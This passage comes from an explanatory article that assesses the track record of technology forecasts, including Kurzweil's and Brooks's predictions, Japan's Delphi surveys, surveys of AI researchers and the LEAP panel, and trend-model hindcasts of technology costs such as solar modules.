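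Part of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from how each divided the book into forecasts. Kurzweil forecast that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one volunteer graded the first false and the second true, for a success rate of 50%. Counted as a single forecast, it would have failed. Luu faced the same choice with Kurzweil's forecast that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked it wrong because only the book-sized computers had come into use, but splitting it into four would give one success and three failures.

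Kurzweil may also have been grading capability, or at most availability, while the volunteers graded how widely a technology was used. One of Armstrong's commenters suggested that Kurzweil calls a technology "common" once it is on sale, whatever it costs and however few people buy it.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52% of the grades were "false" and that false or weakly false grades outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Both sets of forecasts come from the same author and book, so they allow a more direct comparison of horizons than Mullins could make, and the longer-range forecasts did much worse. However, the two exercises used different volunteers and different forecasts, and the forecasts for 2019 included bold ones about virtual reality that nearly everyone graded false.

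Luu objects that Armstrong added up all the grades instead of scoring each forecast. When each statement is scored by its average grade, only 3 of the 105 round to "true", while about 12% of all the individual grades were "true". But Luu's rule is also harsh. A statement that eight volunteers grade true (1) and two grade false (5) averages 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Luu also worries that volunteers who skipped statements distorted the total. For 2019 that can't have mattered much, since 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement and the average volunteer graded 91.

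Some of the failed forecasts may have been wrong only about timing. Armstrong mentions a suggestion that most of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 had come true by 2019, which would mean the events happened up to ten years late. Regrading the forecasts for 2019 in 2029 and 2039 would help show whether events happen about ten years after the dates Kurzweil gives or take twice as long as he expects.

### Brooks's yearly scorecard

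The forecasts of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI since 1976, are much easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Each gives an event as happening "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks judged that the forecasts had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, an update from mid-2026, he graded seven more before their dates had passed and left 19 open.

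A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens too soon. Of the 18 forecasts in Brooks's table on cars, 15 take this form and the other three are "not in my lifetime". Only one of the 18 also has a "by" date, so Brooks can be wrong about cars almost only when something happens earlier than forecast. For example, Brooks forecast that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, so Brooks marks the forecast accurate, while admitting that the date was probably wildly optimistic. The forecast would be just as accurate if the share did not reach 30% until 2060.

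Brooks's forecasts can fail when an event happens earlier than he predicted, and the score then depends on how the event is defined. He forecast that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, served five major cities in 2025 with no driver in the car. If that counts, the event came at least seven years early. Brooks doesn't count it, because Waymo's staff can send instructions to a car that gets stuck and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open.

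Brooks also forecast that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and decided to count Waymo's kind of service when grading that forecast. This made the forecast more likely to fail, but it still looks safe, since Waymo planned to serve ten cities by the end of 2026. If Brooks applied the same definition to the 2032 forecast, however, that forecast would be a clear miss. Brooks explains these decisions in public, so readers can regrade the forecasts themselves.

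Brooks also forecast that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and counts large language models as that thing. Brooks admits having no idea that it would be language models, and calls the date lucky. A strict grader could reject the forecast because language models are a product of deep learning.

### Habits that went with accuracy

Luu found that the least accurate futurists applied one big idea to everything. Kurzweil's was accelerating growth. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu put the actual rise in the United States at about 0.2 years per year. Dixon correctly predicted that phone line prices would fall, but wrongly expected homes to have a huge number of lines by 2005 as a result. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly argues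 that futurists are often too optimistic about timing and show little ability to tell which feasible products will become popular.

For contrast, Luu looked at people remembered for good forecasts. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, scored 4.5 out of 9 on his 2004 forecasts about computing. After Luu's grading, Yegge complained that readers had been too generous. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s gave few dates, but Luu judged their picture of the internet's future remarkably accurate. Luu attributes good forecasts to detailed knowledge of the field and a habit of studying one's own mistakes.

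Brooks follows a similar rule of forecasting only in familiar fields. At the start of 2018, with Bitcoin above $12,000, Brooks nearly forecast when it would fall to $200, but decided against it, having no expertise in its price. Brooks also distinguishes the speeds of research, hype, large-scale deployment and economy-wide change, and thinks many people go wrong by assuming they are the same. Brooks was still surprised when total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, but this does not count as a miss on the scorecard because Brooks had made no forecast about it.

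Knowledge alone was not enough to forecast accurately. Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists for *Visions*, and Kurzweil had founded a company to build speech recognition machines. Luu judged each forecaster's understanding of the subject after learning how the forecasts had turned out, which makes it easy to read deep understanding into a success and shallow thinking into a failure. A fairer test would have graders rate the reasoning without knowing the outcomes.

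Choosing safe questions can also produce a good record. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 of 23 public bets, mostly by betting against people with extreme views. Someone who accepts only bets with a 97% chance of winning has about an even chance of winning 23 in a row. One of Caplan's bets was that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020. He won by a month, as Britain left on 31 January.

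All these audits cover very few people, who may have been chosen because they were famous. One reader of Karnofsky's article suggested that science fiction is less likely to become a classic if the future it depicts soon looks ridiculous. If so, the Big Three were partly selected for accuracy. Luu picked the good forecasters from memory, which favours people with memorable successes.

Having many predictions from each person does not make up for having few forecasters. One mistaken belief about rockets or computer chips can make dozens of forecasts wrong, and Clarke alone supplied 325 of the 458 predictions in Karnofsky's tables. Those 325 are good evidence about Clarke, but he is only one person in a comparison of forecasting habits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock also found that people attached to one big idea forecast badly, and his evidence came from tournaments where many people answered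 the same precise questions.

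## Expert surveys and the effect of question wording

When many experts answer the same questions, one person's mistaken belief can't spoil the whole set of forecasts, as it can in studies of individual futurists. Governments have run such surveys since the 1970s, mostly with the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the decades after the Second World War. Japan has the longest unbroken series and has checked its old forecasts several times.

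### How a Delphi survey works

After each round of anonymous answers, the organisers show the experts a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and invite them to reconsider. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the process ends after a fixed number of rounds, when the experts agree, or when the answers stop changing. The group's forecast is the median answer. Because the experts reply separately, a forceful colleague has less chance to sway the rest.

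In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba examined how repeating the questionnaire changed the answers to Japan's 2015 survey. Forecast dates moved two to three years later on about 20% of the topics. After the experts saw a summary of the earlier answers, the range narrowed on about half of the topics, but the dates they converged on may still have been wrong.

In Japan's sixth survey, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered, so the signed timing error was −18 years. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, sees this as a weakness of the method, because a median hides the few experts who expect a breakthrough soon.

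### What became of Japan's forecasts

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971, and NISTEP, the government's science-policy institute, has run the survey since the fifth round. The experts read several hundred "topics", each a one-sentence description of a future technology or service, and estimate when each will come true over the next 30 years or so. In later surveys, panels of experts grade the old topics as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. Yokoo reports that by the end of 2009 about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had come true at least in part.

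The 70% figure depends heavily on counting forecasts graded as realized "in part". The table shows the grades about 20 years after each survey. They come from *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), a Japanese research body.

| Survey | Year of grading | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
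| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Panels could be generous with the middle grade, "partly realised". One topic in the fifth survey was that human efforts would help balance the earth's heat budget by 2016. The panel gave it that grade in 2009, when the planet was still warming, and Yokoo lists it among the topics that came true more than five years early.

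The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey. The Institute for Future Engineering notes that later surveys asked more often about diffusion, meaning whether people would widely use a technology. Diffusion depends on social conditions, so panels often graded these topics as partly realised. But diffusion topics rose only from 19% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth. Even if no diffusion topic came fully true, that increase would have lowered the fully realised share only from 28% in the first survey to about 25%. The expected dates probably mattered more. Topics that experts expected soon made up 24% of the first survey and 2% of the fifth, and Yokoo found that topics with early dates came true more often.

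A newer follow-up, 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and again found that about 70% had come true at least in part. The researchers looked for press releases and news reports, sent the doubtful topics to a network of experts, and had specialists confirm the verdicts. They included 147 topics that an earlier panel had already graded as not realised, so the sample was harder than one made up only of ungraded topics.

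Yokoo did not compare forecast years with actual years, because it is often hard to say what year a topic came true. The 70% therefore isn't comparable to the 35% in Mullins's audit, which counted an event only if it happened close to the forecast date.

### Did the technology fail, or did people not take it up?

The panels also recorded why topics had not come true. Technical difficulty was the most common reason, and in medicine and health it accounted for more than 75% of the failures. Cost mattered most in energy, transport, construction, space and the sea. In communications, a rival technology often got there first. These examples come from Yokoo:

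| Reason for failure | Topic | Forecast year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | A vaccine against HIV | 2003 |
| Social problem | Organ transplants nearly as common as in Europe and the United States | 2001 |
| Cost | Profitable mining of the deep sea | 2006 |
| Rival technology | A worldwide network for ISDN, a digital telephone system | 2004 |
| Low demand | Wide use of electronic newspapers sent by satellite or terrestrial broadcast | 2001 |

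Only the HIV vaccine is clearly a failure of capability. Surgeons could already transplant organs when the experts made their forecast, so the question was how often they would.

People did get international data links and news on screens, but through the internet, so the ISDN and newspaper topics failed only if read literally. Topics that described a service without naming the equipment could still come true when the technology changed. For example, experts in 1971 forecast a worldwide booking network for transport and hotels by 1980, and Yokoo counts it among the topics that came true. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, revisited a foresight study five years later and found both false alarms and missed developments in medical devices. They attribute these errors to the experts' difficulty in thinking consistently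 about functions instead of particular devices.

For some topics, the forecast date stayed about the same number of years ahead for decades. In 1977 experts expected a way of preventing the spread of cancer by 1993, and in 1992 they expected it by 2007 or 2011, depending on the panel's field. In the ninth survey (2009–2010) they gave 2023 for the first drug and 2032 for general use. The earliest date in each survey was about 15 years away, which is roughly what a forecaster who knew only that the problem was hard would say.

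Experts also dated some topics too late. In the fifth survey, they expected 46 life-science topics to be realised after 2010, but panels judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early.

The ninth survey asked experts when a technology would work somewhere in the world and when people in Japan could use it widely. For some technologies in medicine, hydrogen and nuclear energy, they expected nearly ten years between the two dates. If a survey asks for only one date, each expert has to decide which of the two to give.

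Experts may be particularly bad at predicting when a technology will be widely used. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used a German Delphi survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. Respondents who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were more optimistic, and those who worked in business were the most optimistic. Tichy thinks specialists are too involved in their subject and underestimate how hard it is to put a technology into practice and spread it, and recommends panels that mix top specialists with people who know less. However, this evidence only compares groups of respondents with each other. Showing that the specialists were wrong would require scoring both groups' forecasts against what happened.

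### Surveys of AI researchers

Japan's Delphi surveys included few topics on AI in the years before it took off. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, 岸本 and 富澤 (2025) searched every round for topics that mention AI and found 14 in 1992, none in 2010, and 44 in 2025. The organisers choose the topics a few years ahead, so the list reflects what people are enthusiastic about at the time. Grading the 2010 topics will not reveal this gap, because a follow-up scores only the topics the organisers included.

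The best-known surveys on AI itself come from Katja Grace and colleagues, who in 2016, 2022 and 2023 questioned researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable. For both questions, they told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the years in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

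| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in one year, just after the release of ChatGPT.

The 2016 survey also asked about narrower milestones. Respondents expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, to write high-school essays by 2026 and to drive a truck by 2027. The essay had to earn high marks in a history class and get past plagiarism detectors. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had earned the top grade on Advanced Placement US History, an optional college-level exam for American high-school students that includes essays. Taking that as the date gives a signed timing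 error of −3 years. The translation milestone is harder to date because "most types of text" and "most popular languages" can be interpreted in different ways, but 2024 looks about right. The forecasts for truck driving, writing a bestselling book (2049) and surgery (2053) are still open.

Researchers thought each milestone had an even chance of being reached by its date, so if they were well calibrated, about half the milestones would be reached early. Three milestones are too few to test that, and the first ones that can be scored are bound to include those reached sooner than expected.

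### Two wording effects shown by experiment

The forecast for automating all occupations should not be later than the forecast for automating all tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap can't be the result of asking different kinds of people. But the experiment does not show that a single word caused the gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about a surgeon's work may have made full automation seem more remote.

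Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked for probabilities. Some respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers to both questions, but the fixed-year question produced later dates. For example, a researcher might put the chance of an event at 10% within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 45% within 50, which implies that it reaches a 50% chance more than 50 years from now. Asked directly when the chance would reach 50%, the same researcher might well say 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so the published year depends partly on how many people saw each version.

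Neither experiment shows which wording gives more accurate forecasts. That requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, and too few of the milestones have come due. For now, readers should check which question produced a survey's date for human-level AI before comparing it with another survey's date.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey designed by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, avoids some of these problems (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Since June 2025 it has put monthly questions to 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of the leading AI companies and policy specialists, as well as to superforecasters and members of the public. Many questions name a quantity and a year, and ask for the forecaster's median and 25th and 75th percentiles. For example,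 the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours in 2030, with a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

Asking experts for a range lets the researchers separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Across all questions that allowed this separation, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%. A survey that published only the median of everyone's best guess would show neither.

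The experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions, and slightly faster progress than the superforecasters. That fits Tichy's finding that more knowledgeable respondents were more optimistic. But industry professionals, economists, computer scientists and policy specialists gave similar answers, whereas Tichy's respondents in business differed from the others.

For other questions, experts estimate the probability of an event. One such question was whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems when the panel answered. The median answer was 60%, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. If the event happens, the median forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16 and a forecast of 30% will get 0.49. These scores don't measure how well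 experts predicted the timing, because an expert who expected a solution in 2027 and one who expected it in 2039 could both have answered 90%.

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP also asked about AI progress in general, which no data series measures. The researchers described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" states of AI at the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would then choose each as the best match. These forecasts can be checked by having the panel vote in 2030. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for moderate.

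The institute first announced these figures as the probabilities of each scenario. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that respondents had not given probabilities. An expert whose best guess is that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether certain or only half sure of that guess.

Suppose an expert is sure that the 2030 vote will split 30% slow, 50% moderate and 20% rapid. This expert's answer for "slow" is 30%, even though they see no chance that "slow" will win. Another expert sees a 30% chance that everyone will choose "slow" and a 70% chance that nobody will. The average share this expert expects is also 30%, which here equals the probability that "slow" will win. In general, the answer matches the probability only if the panel votes unanimously and forecasters report the average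 share they expect. If they report their median instead, the second expert's answer is 0%.

Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, citing earlier work on questions settled by a panel's later judgment. He did agree to add that each scenario was only the best match of the three. In December 2025, after further criticism from the blogger titotal, the institute kept the experts' answers but reworded its claim about what they meant. The institute now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

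Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option. In it, by the end of 2030, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expects AI to stall has to choose "slow", and seeing so much progress under that label might push everyone's estimates upward. Murphy replied that "best match" covers anything slower, that three scenarios keep the survey short, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

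To show that wording can matter this much, Bouchard pointed to the 69-year gap and to an earlier survey by the same institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Murphy thinks this problem is particular to very small probabilities. The second version also changed both the answer format and the examples shown, so we can't tell which mattered more. Neither result measures a bias in the scenario question. LEAP's panel saw only one version of that question, and Bouchard accepts that measuring the bias would take at least two.

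Progress may also be uneven. When Bouchard wrote, forecasters on Metaculus did not expect household robots that can do various chores until mid-2032. A panellist voting in 2030 may have to weigh software that has passed the slow scenario against robots that have yet to reach it. Panellists are asked which scenario fits best overall, but the instructions include no rule for weighing one capability against another.

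## Trend models tested on past data

Researchers can test a forecasting formula with a hindcast, in which they give it the figures up to 1990, for example, compute a forecast for 2000 and compare it with the actual figure. They can't rerun a 1990 expert survey with different wording in the same way, because the experts now know what happened. In the archive audits, forecasts from numeric trends did better than opinion, but the forecasters had chosen when to use trends. A hindcast applies one rule to every technology in a collection, so only the researchers' choice of technologies can bias the result.

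### Running a forecast in the past

Two large hindcasts of technology costs share an author, J. Doyne Farmer. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a single formula on 53 technologies. Their hindcast goes like this:

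1. Take the yearly cost of one unit of a technology, adjusted for inflation, such as the price of a solar module per watt.
2. Pick a past year and hide everything after it. Keep only the six latest yearly costs, which give five yearly changes.
3. Average the five changes and continue that average into every later year of the series.
4. Compare each forecast with the actual cost and record the error.
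5. Move forward one year and repeat until the data run out, then go on to the next technology.

The 34 years of solar data yield 406 forecasts, and the whole collection yields 8,212. Many of these forecasts overlap, so one odd year affects many of them, and they amount to far fewer than 8,212 independent tests. Farmer and Lafond therefore generated artificial cost histories from their formula, ran the same hindcast on them, and checked whether the real errors fell within the range of the artificial ones.

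Hiding the later data matters because a formula can fit the past well and still forecast badly. One of the six formulas that Nagy and colleagues tried combines time with cumulative output. It fitted the known data closely but made such large and erratic errors on the hidden data that they dropped it from the comparison.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

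*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ e^(−*at*),

where *p*₀ is the starting cost and *a* the rate of decline. Theodore Wright, writing about aeroplanes in 1936, tied cost to experience instead. In Wright's law,

*p* = *c* *x*^(−*w*),

where *x* is the number of units ever produced and *c* and *w* are constants. Every doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). If *w* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

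Under Wright's law, a government can make a product cheaper sooner by paying for more factories, while under Moore's law it has to wait. Yet in the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues, Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law came close behind. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight lead for Wright's law, and the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

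The economist Devendra Sahal had explained why in 1979. If cumulative output grows exponentially, so that *x* = *x*₀ e^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes

*p* = *c* *x*₀^(−*w*) e^(−*wgt*),

which is Moore's law with *a* = *wg*. Output did grow roughly exponentially for nearly all 62 technologies. Solar power shows how the numbers fit together. According to the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the cost of solar panels has fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues put the doubling time at about three years, which implies a fall of 7–9% a year, and Farmer and Lafond measured about 10% a year since 1980.

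The hindcasts cannot show whether producing more of a technology makes it cheaper, because that would take many technologies whose output stopped growing exponentially, and the database has almost none. The errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so which law a forecaster uses matters less than which technology they are forecasting.

### Why the error grows with the horizon

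Farmer and Lafond treat cost as a random walk with drift. They work with the logarithm of cost, *y*, because a steady percentage fall then becomes a straight line. Each year *y* changes by an average amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock, and the shocks have variance *K*². After *h* years, the actual value is

*y*(*t* + *h*) = *y*(*t*) + μ*h* + (the sum of *h* shocks).

The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average of the last *m* yearly changes. Call that estimate *M*. The forecast is *y*(*t*) + *Mh*, and subtracting it from the actual value leaves the error:

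error = *h*(μ − *M*) + (the sum of *h* shocks).

The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to *hK*². An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*. Multiplying it by *h* multiplies the variance by *h*², which gives *h*²*K*²/*m*. The first part of the error depends on past shocks and the second on future ones, so the two variances also add:

error variance = *K*²(*h* + *h*²/*m*).

The *h* term comes from chance variation in future years. The *h*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend. It is small at first but grows with the square of the horizon, and it equals the *h* term when the forecast covers as many years as the past data. The table uses *K* = 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's figure for solar modules. A typical error (one standard deviation) of "2.3 times" means that something forecast to cost $1 could easily cost $2.30 or 43 cents.

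| Horizon | Future shocks, *h* | Misjudged trend, *h*²/*m*, with 5 past changes | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 years | 5 | 5 | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 20 years | 20 | 80 | 4.5 times | 2.6 times |

In the hindcasts, the errors grew with the horizon in the proportion the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because the shocks are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter for this persistence and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors, although averaging the estimates for individual technologies gives only about 0.25. The match in overall size is therefore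 partly a result of how they chose the value. It is more impressive that a single value fitted all twenty horizons.

Starting from the 2013 price, Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar modules would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, with a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. The simple formula, without the correction, would have put that chance at about 1%. Their central forecast for 2023 works out at about 33 cents a watt in 2020 dollars, and modules actually cost about 26 cents, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* The trend was a good guide, though it slightly underestimated the fall in price. But the 95% range for 2023 ran from about 8 cents to $1.40, so almost any plausible price would have fallen inside it.

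At horizons beyond 11 years, progress across the 53 technologies tended to be somewhat slower than the trend implied. Trend forecasts are probably more optimistic than this suggests, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole period. These included petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity, which a forecaster in the 1970s could not have known to leave out.

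Faster-improving technologies were also harder to forecast. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, the size of the shocks, *K*, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year would therefore have shocks of about 0.4, nearly three times those of solar modules.

### Energy experts against trend models

Meng and colleagues (2021) tested experts and trend models on the same questions in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a low, a middle and a high estimate. Meng and colleagues found six energy technologies with both past elicitations and known costs. They forecast 2019 costs with four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, using only the data available in earlier years. No forecast reached more than ten years ahead.

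*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. For 2030, the experts again gave narrower ranges than the models in most cases, which suggests that the experts are still overconfident.

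Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that widespread support for clean energy sped up progress across the sector. If so, the six results are not independent, since the same subsidies could push them all in the same direction. The researchers also warn against concluding that models usually beat experts.

Experts can also be too optimistic, so a forecaster can't correct for their bias without knowing its direction. Forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite. In Tichy's Delphi survey, respondents who knew more were more optimistic.

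Experts may do better if researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to convert the ratings into learning rates. In a check on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83–100%. Wide ranges overlap more easily, so that figure means little unless we know how wide the ranges were, but the method is promising for technologies too new to have a trend.

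### Two decades of low solar forecasts

The main scenario in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) 2018 *World Energy Outlook* had yearly additions of solar capacity falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. By October 2025, the agency expected additions of nearly 600 GW that year, more than six times the scenario's 2035 level, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

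Koomey attributes such misses to the IEA's practice of raising its starting point to the latest figure each year and then projecting nearly flat yearly additions from there. This is in effect a no-change baseline, which is a poor rule for a quantity that has been growing exponentially.

In the IEA's defence, these are scenarios, not forecasts. The main scenario of 2018 assumed that governments would renew their current policies and do little more. Koomey considers its logic inconsistent even under that assumption. If the world has 500 GW of solar panels and adds 100 GW a year for 15 years, the total reaches 2,000 GW. That is two doublings, so panels become 36–44% cheaper at the historical learning rate. A price drop that large should lead people to buy more than 100 GW a year.

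Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar. In 2019 Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, expected yearly installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024, but they reached about 135 GW in 2020, despite the pandemic. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* also reports that in 2019 BloombergNEF forecast 124–157 GW for 2021, then later raised its range to 160–209 GW. But energy models do not underrate every new technology. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture feature prominently in modelled plans, though their deployment depends on land, infrastructure and public acceptance, which the models represent poorly.

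Extending the growth curve instead would have led to the opposite error. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that, on its past trend, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, which is now out of reach. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reported that the IEA expected solar to become the largest source of electricity, which is only part of energy use, in 2033. But the earlier IEA high-renewables scenario that Farmer and Lafond compared with their trend had solar panels supplying only 16% of electricity in 2050, which looks much too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that output is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

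The agency's outlooks are still fairly flat. Its 2025 Current Policies Scenario has solar growing by about 540 GW a year, roughly the 2024 level (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). In November 2026 the agency forecast 3,600 GW of additions between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). If that covers six calendar years, it averages 600 GW a year, about what the agency expected for 2025. A flat forecast might be right this time, because growth has to slow before about 2036. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by then if they kept growing at their current rates.

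### Curves with a ceiling

A cost can keep falling for decades, but the share of people who use a product can't pass 100%. Forecasters of uptake therefore use S-shaped curves, which start slowly, speed up and level off. The best known is the logistic curve:

*y* = *L* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *y* is the share of people using the product at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed, and *t*₀ is the date when uptake reaches half the ceiling.

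Long before *t*₀, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the curve is very nearly

*y* ≈ *L* exp(−*kt*₀) × exp(*kt*).

This is exponential growth. We can estimate *k* and the product *L* exp(−*kt*₀) from the data, but not *L* and *t*₀ separately, because many pairs of them give the same product. Tripling the ceiling and moving the halfway date ln 3/*k* years later barely changes the early curve. The table compares two such curves, both with *k* = 0.5.

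| Year | Ceiling of 30%, halfway in year 8 | Ceiling of 90%, halfway in year 10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 8.1% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| 12 | 26.4% | 64.0% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 85.3% |

In year 4, a survey with a margin of error of one percentage point could not tell these curves apart, even though the technology could end up reaching either a third of the population or nearly all of it. The growth rate of a logistic curve is *k*(1 − *y*/*L*), where *k* is the initial growth rate, *y* is uptake and *L* is the ceiling, so the ceiling affects the data only by slowing growth. When uptake is at 5% of its ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 5%, which survey noise can easily hide. Logistic curves fitted to a few years of data on AI use have the same problem.

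The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model in 1969 that gives a reason for the S-shape. Some people adopt a product on their own initiative, and others copy those who already have it. If *F* is the share of eventual buyers who have adopted so far,

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*),

where *p* measures innovation and *q* imitation. With *p* = 0, this is the logistic curve. With *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, sales peak after about six years, when 46% of eventual buyers have adopted.

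To see where the ceiling enters, write *Y* for the number of adopters so far and *L* for the eventual number. Yearly sales are then

*pL* + (*q* − *p*)*Y* − (*q*/*L*)*Y*².

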